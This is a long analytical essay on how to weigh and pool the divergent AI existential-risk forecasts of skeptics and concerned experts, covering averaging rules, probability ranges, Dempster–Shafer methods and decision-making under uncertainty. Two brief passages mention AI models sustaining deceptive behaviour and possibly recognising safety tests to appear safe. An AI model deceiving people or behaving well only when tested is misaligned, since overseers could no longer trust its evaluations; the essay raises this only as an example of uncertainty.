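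It can also be reasonable to trust someone less because of their conclusion. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates a share larger than the whole bill, the other needn't adjust their own answer toward it. To some skeptics, a 20% chance of catastrophe looked like that kind of mistake, and 0.1% looked like one to some of the concerned. But someone who always discounts opponents for disagreeing can never learn from a disagreement, so they also need evidence of unreliability that doesn't depend on the disputed answer.

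The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate. This is the best evidence of that kind, and it doesn't support either side's distrust of the other. The 22 participants couldn't have known about this result in 2023, but onlookers who know it now have less reason than the participants had to dismiss either group.

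Distrust has more direct support than the other four explanations, because participants said in advance whose changes of mind they would ignore. But it is probably hard to separate from different priors. Someone who starts at 0.1% will find it hard to trust a person at 20%, so they will learn less from that person's evidence. A modest difference at the start can therefore survive a long discussion even if everyone means well.

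### How far other people move

Arguments between committed opponents seldom end in agreement, so the AI debate is not unusual in this respect. If it were, these five explanations would matter less. About a third of the 29 scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported a change in belief. Five said their opponents had not changed their beliefs enough given the results, and no one said the results favoured the other side. One arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that no result so far had warranted it.

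Those scholars were a favourable sample, since everyone who responded had finished a project or nearly finished one. In the AI study, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, so by a loose standard they updated more than the scholars did. They updated less by a stricter standard, because nobody's forecast crossed 5%.

People who know little about AI risk seem to change their estimates more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for about another 13. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes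 human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
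| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience's average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a change of 0.26 in log odds. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median changed by 0.29 and the skeptics' by 0.18. The audience of newcomers therefore moved about as much in an hour as the two well-read groups did in two months of discussion with each other, though the comparison is rough because the audience figure is an average and the others are medians.

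Under Bayes' rule, an argument is new evidence only the first time someone hears it, so people who already know the arguments should hardly change their probabilities when they hear them again. The small changes among the 22 participants would then mean that most had already taken the main arguments into account. This explanation fits the concerned group better than the skeptics, who had to read a lot of material on AI risk for the project and still barely changed their probabilities.

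The Harvard result can also be read less favorably. The newcomers heard mainly from an advocate, and after a single hour their confidence had risen more than anyone else's. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility, and also that people chose to attend an event with an alarming title. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, there was no comparison group, and only two of the ten experts changed their answers. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the survey set no date for the outcome, so its percentages aren't comparable with those for 2100.

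The survey of scholars and the Harvard event both suggest that an onlooker would have learned little just from knowing that 22 committed people failed to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a similar project on another divisive subject would have turned out the same way.

### Whether agreement would have meant accuracy

Aumann's theorem guarantees only that people who meet its conditions will agree, and they can agree on an answer that leaves out most of what they know. Suppose Ann sees one of two tossed coins and Ben sees the other, and someone asks them for the probability that the coins match. Each says 50%, whatever they have seen. Repeating "50%" tells neither of them anything, although they could find the answer immediately by describing their coins. So if the two groups had both settled on 3%, an onlooker would probably have adopted that figure, but the agreement alone wouldn't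 have shown that it reflected most of what the groups knew.

People can also agree because one side gives way, even if that side was closer to the truth. In the 2022 tournament, experts initially forecast much higher computing use in AI by 2030 than superforecasters did. Discussion brought the groups closer, with the experts lowering their forecasts and the superforecasters raising theirs a little. Given how fast AI computing has grown, the experts' original forecasts now look more accurate than their revised ones. Few people entered early forecasts on such questions, so this only illustrates what can go wrong.

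The number of people who agree matters less than whether they would have made the same mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the average judgement of a large group tends toward the truth if each member is somewhat reliable and their errors are unrelated. If n equally accurate people have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, 22 people are equivalent to about 1.9 independent people. Discussion can make everyone more accurate by spreading facts, but it mainly raises the correlation when it spreads opinions.

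To tell these apart, the organisers would have needed to see how people came to agree. If participants had changed their forecasts privately, cited particular facts, and become more accurate on short-range questions at the same time, their agreement would have been good evidence. If they had moved after seeing everyone else's numbers, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence. At least one skeptic in the adversarial collaboration raised a forecast partly because most other people's were higher.

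## Combining the forecasts: averages, odds and ranges

An onlooker can't tell from the disagreement alone which group to believe, so they may want to use both forecasts. A pooling rule turns several people's probabilities into one. The adversarial collaboration's final medians were 0.12% and 20%. One of the two most common rules combines them into 10.1%, and the other into 1.7%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk of existential catastrophe exceeds 5%, whether to take it depends on which rule is used.

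### Two kinds of average

The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is (0.12% + 20%)/2 = 10.06%. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product. The skeptics' odds are 1 to 832 and the concerned group's are 1 to 4, so the product is 1 to 3,329 and its square root is 1 to 57.7, or a probability of 1.7%. This is the midpoint between the groups in log odds, and each group would have to change its odds by a factor of 14 to reach it.

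The arithmetic mean suits an onlooker who thinks that one of the groups is right and gives each an even chance. The geometric mean suits someone who sees the two forecasts as rough measurements of the same risk, each likely to be too high or too low by some factor. The two rules also treat extreme forecasts very differently:

| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
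|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptics' median) | 20% (concerned median) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% (lowest individual) | 20% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.12% | 55% (highest individual) | 27.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.38% (tournament superforecasters) | 3% (tournament AI experts) | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The arithmetic mean barely depends on how low the low forecast is. Averaging 20% with any tiny forecast gives about 10%, so the skeptics could have said one in a million without making any practical difference. The geometric mean is sensitive to changes in either forecast, including tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the skeptic who raised a tiny forecast a hundredfold had been one of only two forecasters, the geometric mean would have risen tenfold. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

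The choice of rule changes the combined forecast by a factor of six here because the groups' forecasts are so far apart. If one small probability is r times another, their arithmetic mean is about (1 + r)/(2√r) times their geometric mean. For the tournament's medians, r is about 8, so the arithmetic mean is only 1.6 times the geometric mean.

Pooling all 22 individual forecasts doesn't avoid the choice. Their arithmetic mean is about 12%, but their median is 2.2%, halfway between the highest skeptic forecast (2%) and the lowest forecast from a concerned participant (2.4%). That median depends on the organisers recruiting equal numbers from each side. With 12 skeptics and ten concerned participants, it would probably have been 2% or less.

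Any number between the two medians is also a weighted average of them. 1.7% is what you get by giving the skeptics 92% of the weight and the concerned group 8%. The groups' nearly equal accuracy on resolved questions doesn't support weights that uneven, so the geometric mean needs some other justification.

### Arguments for each average

Elkin and Pettigrew show in *Opinion Pooling* (2025) that no rule for producing a single number has every property one might want. The arithmetic mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the forecasts it combines, and it is smaller whenever those forecasts differ. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the two groups' medians will have an average squared error of 0.020, and their mean, 10.06%, will have a squared error of 0.010. If one happens, the figures will be 0.819 and 0.809. So an onlooker who would otherwise toss a coin to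 decide which group to believe can expect a smaller squared error from averaging the two medians, whether or not a catastrophe happens.

Elkin and Pettigrew prove that no other rule offers this guarantee, but the guarantee compares averaging only with tossing a coin. The geometric mean of 1.7% has a squared error of 0.0003 if there is no catastrophe and 0.966 if there is one. Which average does better therefore depends on whether a catastrophe happens, which is what the forecasters are trying to predict.

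Asking for the number closest to both sides doesn't help either, because the answer depends on the definition of distance. It is the arithmetic mean if distance means squared difference, and the geometric mean of odds if distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the value of information.

The main argument for the geometric mean is that it has a property called external Bayesianity, which means that people get the same number whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating on shared evidence. This holds only if everyone agrees on how much more likely the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't.

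Evidence ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming, for example, would move the groups to 1.2% and 71%.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 36.3% | 52.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.8% | 14.8% |

Elkin and Pettigrew think this 16-point gap, which depends only on the order of pooling and updating, may not be a flaw in the arithmetic mean, even though it looks like a serious one. They imagine two equally expert people at a racecourse. Daniel thinks a horse probably won yesterday, while Fang thinks it probably lost. When they learn that it won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. In 1968 Howard Raiffa proved that pooling first and updating afterwards has this effect, because it changes each person's weight in proportion to the probability they gave to the evidence.

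In the AI example, the concerned group had considered the alarming evidence 2.8 times as likely as the skeptics had. Its weight therefore rises from 50% to 73%, and the groups' forecasts of 1.2% and 71% combine to give 52.8%. An onlooker who thinks one group is right should want the weights to change in this way, rather than keep averaging the groups equally after one of them has predicted events better.

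The geometric mean has a different weakness, because its result can depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. In the thousand-year survey, participants gave separate probabilities for three kinds of extinction by 2100. The skeptics' medians add up to 0.06% and the concerned group's to 15.5%. Pooling those totals gives 1.04%, while pooling each kind separately and adding the results gives 0.85%. The probability falls because the groups disagree about which kind of extinction is most likely. The arithmetic mean gives the same total either way.

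### Keeping the range

Both averages also hide how much the forecasters disagreed. A pooled 10% could come from two people who both said 10% or from two groups 20 points apart. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people who disagree should not have to settle on one number before they have investigated further. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, develop that argument into a pooling rule that produces a set of probabilities.

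Levi distinguished the consensus people need at the start of an inquiry from the consensus they may reach at the end of it. At the start, they should keep what they agree on and suspend judgement about the rest, so that they don't reject anyone's view before testing it. Suspending judgement between two probabilities means ruling out neither for reasoning or making decisions. Neither 10.1% nor 1.7% meets this standard, because neither group's median forecaster believes either figure and no new evidence produced them. They are closer to the result of a vote or a bargain. The two median forecasters do agree that the risk is no lower than 0.12% and no higher than 20%, which leaves that range.

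Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, arrive at the same range by considering bets. The ticket described earlier pays $100 if AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone who gives that a 0.12% chance would buy the ticket for less than 12 cents and sell it for more. Someone who gives it a 20% chance would buy for less than $20 and sell for more. Both would therefore buy below 12 cents and sell above $20, but at prices in between, the first would sell and the second would buy.

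If the two regard each other as epistemic peers, each should take the other's refusal as a warning. The person at 20% should worry about paying too much and lower their buying price to 12 cents, and the person at 0.12% should worry about selling too cheaply and raise their selling price to $20. The lower probability is then the highest price at which both would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which both would sell. But at the average price of $10.06, the first person would expect to lose $9.94 by selling a ticket, and the second would expect to lose the same amount by buying one.

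The participants didn't regard each other as equally reliable, so this argument wouldn't have persuaded many of them. It applies better to an observer who has seen the accuracy records and has no strong reason to trust one group over the other.

A range also has external Bayesianity. Someone who holds a range updates each probability in it separately, so the same alarming evidence changes the range to 1.2%–71%, which is wider in percentage points than before. Stewart and Nielsen (2018) show that, in certain cases, enough evidence narrows a set of probabilities to nearly a single value.

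A range can't combine knowledge that each side holds privately. If a concerned participant learns something alarming and can't share it, the upper end may rise but the lower end stays where it was. Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend this on the grounds that something only one side knows isn't common ground. That is reasonable for people starting a joint investigation, but it may frustrate an onlooker who wants the best estimate available today.

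Extreme forecasts affect a range even more than they affect either average, because the lowest and highest forecasts are its ends. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that a person who knows a group will report a range can widen it by submitting an extreme number. Using the two groups' medians limits how much any one person can change the range.

### Every value between, or only the two ends?

Someone who keeps both 0.12% and 20% still has to decide whether to include 5%, which is neither group's median. Levi would include it, because he thought that every weighted average of two rival probabilities is a possible resolution of the dispute, and that people who have suspended judgement shouldn't rule out possible resolutions. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a result about accuracy that fits this view. For every number below 0.12% or above 20%, there is another number that both groups would expect to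 be more accurate, but this isn't true of any number in between. The result is a reason to exclude numbers outside the range, but it isn't a positive reason to include those inside it.

Elkin and Wheeler allow the values in between but don't require them, because averaging can contradict something everyone agrees on. In their example, two meteorologists disagree about the chances of rain tomorrow and of a biased coin landing heads, but agree that the coin toss has no bearing on the rain. If they average their probabilities, heads becomes evidence of rain.

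The same thing would happen with the AI forecasts. Most participants thought that US growth averaging 4% a year would be irrelevant to the risk from AI, but they disagreed about how likely such growth was. The skeptics' median probability was 10% and the concerned group's was 25%. If a skeptic and a concerned participant each held their group's median forecasts and considered growth irrelevant, an onlooker who averaged their forecasts would have to put the risk of catastrophe at 14.3% if the growth happened and 9.2% if it didn't.

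Elkin and Wheeler find it absurd to pay for information that everyone considers useless. They also show that people who adopt the average but still treat the coin as irrelevant can be led to accept a set of bets on which they expect to lose. A defender of averaging could reply that growth of 4% would show that the concerned group forecasts better, and would therefore be a reason to believe its forecast about catastrophe too. That reply is sensible only if skill at forecasting GDP is related to skill at forecasting AI catastrophe.

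Elkin and Wheeler's own account allows for such cases. They imagine two people who know that two urns have the same mixture of red and white balls, 99 of one colour and one of the other. One person is sure that the common colour is red, and the other is sure that it is white. At first, neither thinks a ball drawn from one urn would reveal anything about the other urn, but both realise that it would once they discover that they disagree.

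For many decisions, it makes no difference whether we use the full range of probabilities or only its two ends. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that some decision rules give the same answer either way. One such rule is to judge each option by its worst expected result, which always occurs at one end or the other. Levi's own rule permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the set, so including the values in between can change which options are permitted.

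Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A government can do nothing, pay 2 units to halve the risk, or pay 6 units to eliminate it. Doing nothing is best if the risk is below 4%, halving it is best between 4% and 8%, and eliminating it is best above 8%. Under Levi's rule, someone who keeps only the probabilities 0.12% and 20% can choose to do nothing or to eliminate the risk, but not to halve it. If they also keep every value in between, they can choose any of the three.

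It would be odd to rule out the moderate option just because neither median falls between 4% and 8%. The medians only summarise the groups, and several participants gave forecasts between the two medians, including 1%, 2%, 2.4% and 18%. That is a good practical reason to keep those in-between values unless a shared judgement, like the one about growth, matters to the decision.

### Belief and plausibility

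All the methods so far start from the probabilities that participants gave. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a probability mixes how much the evidence supports catastrophe with how little anyone knows. The brief, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, proposes using Dempster–Shafer theory to separate the two.

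Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The theory's "belief" in a star is the share of the evidence that supports it, which is 1/6. Its "plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, which is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

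An expert's view then becomes a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so ignorance drops out. Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability, and the same belief can lie behind very different probabilities. The brief illustrates this with the groups' starting medians of 0.1% and 25%, which differ by a factor of 250:

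| | Certain it will happen (belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, the groups agree completely about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. If that were the real situation, more argument about whether AI is dangerous would waste time, and the groups should discuss the evidence for safety instead.

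The example shows only that this is mathematically possible. Lohn acknowledges that nobody asked the participants for triplets and that their written arguments suggest different levels of belief. People who had studied AI risk for years would also probably not describe themselves as 99.8% ignorant.

The 250-fold gap also depends on how one converts triplets into probabilities. Dividing the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe is just as natural, and it would turn the same two triplets into probabilities of 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned group, which is only a twofold gap.

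### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory also has rules for combining experts. To apply them to the final medians, one has to decide what the skeptics' other 99.88% and the concerned group's other 80% mean. If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, with no ignorance, there are four combinations:

| Skeptics | Concerned | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.12% | Catastrophe, 20% | 0.024% | Agree that it happens |
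| None, 99.88% | None, 80% | 79.904% | Agree that it doesn't |
| Catastrophe, 0.12% | None, 80% | 0.096% | Conflict |
| None, 99.88% | Catastrophe, 20% | 19.976% | Conflict |

The two conflicting rows add up to 20.072%. Dempster's rule discards them and scales up the rest, so catastrophe gets 0.024/79.928, or 0.03%. This leaves no ignorance, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 0.024% and plausibility is 0.024% plus the 20.072% conflict, or about 20.1%.

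Dempster's rule gives a probability only a quarter of the skeptics' forecast. When neither group assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds, and 1 to 832 times 1 to 4 is 1 to 3,329. Any forecast below 50% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, including the concerned group's 20%.

Multiplying odds makes sense only if each expert has separate evidence and started from 50%. Under Bayes' rule, two people who share a prior and have separate evidence should multiply their odds and then divide by the prior odds. If Ann and Ben both started at 2%, their forecasts of 17% and 0.2% would combine to 2%. Dempster's rule, which omits the division, would give 0.04%. If the skeptics and the concerned group had both started at 1%, dividing by the prior odds would put their combined risk at 2.9% instead of 0.03%.

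A pooled probability can be reasonable even if it falls outside the range of the forecasts. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Many people think the doctor should now be more than 97% confident, and the case for this is especially strong if the two used different information. Elkin and Wheeler reject this conclusion when the doctor and colleague have the same evidence, because the colleague's slightly lower confidence is then no reason to become more confident.

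After eight weeks of discussion, the skeptics and the concerned group were much closer to having the same evidence, so treating participants as independent leads to absurd results. If all 11 concerned participants had said 20%, Dempster's rule would combine their forecasts into a risk of about one in four million, and each additional person who said 20% would lower it further. Similarly, Yager's rule would count two people who both said 20% as 32% in conflict.

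Lohn states that both rules are for independent assessments and recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have studied the same evidence. With no ignorance, this is the geometric mean of odds, so it gives 1.7% again. Lohn praises the method for external Bayesianity but defines that property as getting the same answer whatever order the forecasts are combined in. That is a different property, and the arithmetic mean also has it in the brief's example, where the two orders are combining experts A and B and then adding C, or pairing each of them with C first.

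The results also depend heavily on how much ignorance an analyst assigns. In one of its examples, the brief treats experts as only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance. Applying that and the two extreme assumptions to the final medians gives:

| Assumption about the groups | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.02% | 20.1% |
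| 30% reliable | Dempster | 4.3% | 54.2% |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 4.2% | 55.0% |
| Everything except the stated risk is ignorance | Either | 20.1% | 100% |

Under Dempster's rule, belief in catastrophe rises about 140-fold between the first assumption and the 30% one, far more than the sixfold difference between the two averages, even though the groups' forecasts don't change. Yager's result with no ignorance is similar to the range from 0.12% to 20%, but means something different. Its lower end, 0.02%, is the product of the two forecasts, so adding a third group at 20% would reduce it further, while the lower end of a credal set would stay at 0.12%. Lohn warns that when experts conflict, belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability.

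According to Lohn, the researchers who ran the two forecasting studies have since written that alternative frameworks, including these techniques, deserve more weight in future. The brief cites *Belief Updating in AI-risk Debates*, a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. As Lohn reports it, the statement supports trying other ways to express uncertainty, but it doesn't endorse either combination rule or any particular figure for the 22 participants.

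Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on those rules. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn admits that the answers would be no easier to check than the probabilities. But they could show whether a skeptic who says 0.12% has good evidence that AI will be safe or has merely seen no good evidence that it will be dangerous.

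## Deciding how wide the range should stay

Someone who keeps a range instead of a pooled number still has to choose its ends, and the two studies allow very different choices:

| Ends of the range | Outcome by 2100 | Range | Width (points) | Ratio | Width (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament medians | Extinction | 0.38% to 3% | 2.6 | 8 | 2.09 |
| Collaboration's final medians | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% to 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
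| Collaboration's lowest and highest forecasts | Existential catastrophe | 0.0001% to 55% | 55 | 550,000 | 14.0 |

### Choosing the ends

Nobody picked the tournament's participants for their opinions, so the medians show what a typical superforecaster and a typical AI expert thought about extinction in 2022. But the range between the medians leaves out many participants, since about half of the superforecasters gave less than 0.38% and about half of the AI experts gave more than 3%.

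A range between the adversarial collaboration's two medians would also leave out half of each group. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the distance between the medians is a poor measure of how widely informed opinion varies. That selection matters less for a credal set, which should contain the probabilities that survive criticism. A sensible way to find those probabilities is to recruit capable people who hold opposing views and have them criticise each other's estimates for eight weeks.

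The two studies also asked about different events. A range of 0.12% to 3% takes its low end from one study and its high end from the other, so it isn't a range for either extinction or existential catastrophe.

In log odds, about two-thirds of the collaboration's extra width comes from moving the upper end from 3% to 20%, so the choice is mainly about whether to include 20%. One reason to leave it out is that the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, gave a median of only 5% for a much milder event, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The 20% figure is therefore the view of one school within the field. But that school includes people who have worked on this question for years, and the skeptics' main objections, such as the lack of real examples in 2023, were reasons for doubt rather than proof of an error.

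A range from the lowest individual forecast to the highest includes everyone, but its width depends on very few people. Two skeptics finished at 0.0001%, one of them after correcting a typing error. Without those two, the lowest forecast is 0.02%, and the ratio of the highest forecast to the lowest falls from 550,000 to 2,750.

A range of 0.12% to 20% is a reasonable starting point for existential catastrophe. Of the three ranges, only the tournament's is about extinction.

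### Does a failed discussion justify the full range?

The groups still disagreed after months of argument, which gives an onlooker some reason to keep the whole range between their estimates open, because the discussion made one explanation of the gap less likely.

Suppose that before the adversarial collaboration, an observer thought there was a 50% chance that the skeptics gave low forecasts because they had never properly considered the case for AI risk. If so, eight weeks of reading and debate would probably have raised their forecasts a lot, say with 80% probability. If the skeptics already knew the case and rejected it, a large rise would have been unlikely, say 10%. There was no large rise, so the probability that ignorance explained the low forecasts falls from 50% to 18%. An observer who had planned to discount those forecasts as uninformed would lose most of the reason for doing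 so. The high forecasts were tested less rigorously, because nobody gave the concerned group a reading list of skeptical work.

The two groups' nearly equal track records do much more than their deadlock to justify keeping both ends of the range. A skeptic who judged the arguments correctly and one who stubbornly misjudged them would both finish where they started, and the same is true of the concerned participants. We therefore can't infer from the deadlock that either group judged well. An astronomer and an astrologer could also argue for eight weeks without either changing their mind, but we would still drop the astrologer's probabilities because the astronomer has a far better record.

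If the shared evidence supports only one probability, at least one of the two medians must be wrong. The range can still include both for now, just as a detective can keep two suspects without thinking that both committed the crime.

### Several probabilities or one

The philosopher James Joyce defends credal sets on the ground that some evidence is too unspecific to support any exact number. He calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage that the philosopher Adam Elga quotes and then argues against in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Elga gives an example that makes Joyce's view attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist that the next object has a 54% chance of being toothpaste, and a faster computer wouldn't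 help us choose a number.

On this view, the width of the range should reflect ignorance rather than chance. If one ball in ten is red, the probability of drawing a red one is exactly 10%, so the range has no width. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, even where researchers have precise measurements. For example, some evidence suggests that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

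Elga replies that someone with a range can pass up free money. Suppose a dealer makes two offers in a row for the $100 ticket on existential catastrophe, both announced in advance:

| Offer | Expected gain at 0.12% | Expected gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket for $4 | −$3.88 | +$16 |
| Sell a ticket for $6 | +$5.88 | −$14 |

Accepting both offers guarantees a profit of $2. Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one of them, because every probability is above 4% or below 6%. But for someone who keeps a range of 0.12% to 20%, each offer looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, and many rules for deciding with ranges therefore permit them to refuse both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

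One response is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, which would make the ticket worth exactly $10.06. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too unspecific to determine a single probability, it is hard to see how it could determine an exact price.

Defenders of ranges have answered in two ways. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that at least one rule for deciding with ranges forbids refusing both bets. Elga accepted this in an erratum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), argue instead that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of choices. They think a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets, and note that the rule Chandler recommends has odd consequences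 in other problems.

The dispute continues. A forum post from July 2026, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion and uses it to dismiss the argument, which relies on probability ranges, that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over any other.

Elga requires each person to have a single credence, but he doesn't claim that everyone with the same evidence must have the same one. An onlooker who agrees with him could settle on 5% and still regard both 0.12% and 20% as reasonable.

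The bets show why governments should consider related policy decisions together. A government might refuse a cheap precaution because the risk could be as low as 0.12%, then later refuse to relax an expensive one because the risk could be as high as 20%. Each refusal is defensible by itself, but if swapping the expensive precaution for the cheap one would have saved money and given the same protection, the government has made the mistake Elga describes.

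### When new evidence widens the range

Roger White, another philosopher, objects to ranges because learning something can make them wider, an effect called dilation. In his puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, you know nothing about a certain statement, so your range for it runs from 0% to 100%. White, who knows whether it is true, writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He also paints over the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50%.

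The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability of heads must now equal your probability that the statement is true, so your range for heads has widened from exactly 50% to everything between 0% and 100%. The same would happen if the denial landed face up. White finds this absurd, because if you know in advance that you will end up with that range, you should apparently have it already.

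The usual reply is that each probability in the set has changed for a good reason. Someone who was sure the statement was true should now be sure of heads, and someone who was sure it was false should now be sure of tails. The credences of a group of people who each started with a different single credence would spread out in the same way without anyone making a mistake. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats dilation as more of a problem and proposes adding further layers of confidence about the probabilities themselves, so that the top layer largely avoids it.

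The puzzle is less severe with a narrower range. If the statement is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, someone might give it a probability of 0.12% to 20%. They will then give heads the same range if the coin lands with the statement face up, and 80% to 99.88% if it lands with the denial face up. The range for heads is still wider than before the toss, but its position now depends on which side they saw.

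Something similar can happen with evidence about AI. If a model behaves perfectly in a safety test, a person who thinks models can't recognise tests will be reassured, while a person who thinks models can recognise them will learn much less. Someone who keeps both views open may end up with a wider range of probabilities that the model is safe than they had before the test. So a range that widens after new evidence isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning.

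### Ranges too wide to learn from

A range from 0% to 100% has a worse problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Under the standard rule, each probability in the set changes separately by Bayes' rule, and none drops out. If evidence is L times likelier when catastrophe is coming, a probability p becomes

Lp / (Lp + 1 − p).

If p is 0 or 1, the result is the same as p, whatever the value of L. Every value in between is still the result of some starting probability, so the range always stays at 0% to 100%. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that you can't learn from data, however strong, with the standard rule or one of its rivals, the Geometric rule, unless you start with some prior information.

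Ranges that stop short of 0% and 100% can learn, but the wide ones do it slowly. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 5%. This is how strong new evidence would have to be to put the whole range on one side of that threshold, assuming that everyone agrees on what the evidence means:

| Starting range | To lift every value above 5% | To bring every value below 5% |
|---|---|---|
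| 0.38% to 3% | 14 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | Already below |
| 0.12% to 20% | 44 times | 4.8 times likelier if it isn't |
| 0.0001% to 55% | 53,000 times | 23 times |
| 0% to 100% | No evidence is enough | No evidence is enough |

If the range includes every individual forecast from the adversarial collaboration, two people's answers make it almost impossible for alarming evidence to settle the matter. This is a better reason to reject that range than its size.

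The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by belief inertia. He thought that people who claim to know nothing should not expect to reach any conclusion, and that ranges slightly narrower than 0% to 100% can still lead to sensible results. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that a range of 0% to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to change the rule and drop any probability function that gave the evidence an extremely small chance, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has worked out exactly how this would work.

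It is also unclear whether this proposal would narrow the range for AI. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's resolved AI questions, but by too little to disqualify anyone, and those questions tested views about AI's progress rather than its danger.

### Should policy use these probabilities at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, debating whether the range should end at 10% or 20% is a waste of time.

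In the adversarial collaboration, Stella, whose arguments for concern were among the most careful, called her forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". Gus, a skeptic, thought such long-term forecasts were very unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well that far ahead. They cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting up to 25 years ahead did better than simple extrapolation on some kinds of question, though much worse than they had done over two years. That is mildly encouraging, but those questions were about slow changes in world politics.

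In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) is partly sympathetic to the case against using the numbers. She is very worried about existential risk from AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous it is. But she compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. She expects that if governments started acting on speculative arguments, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

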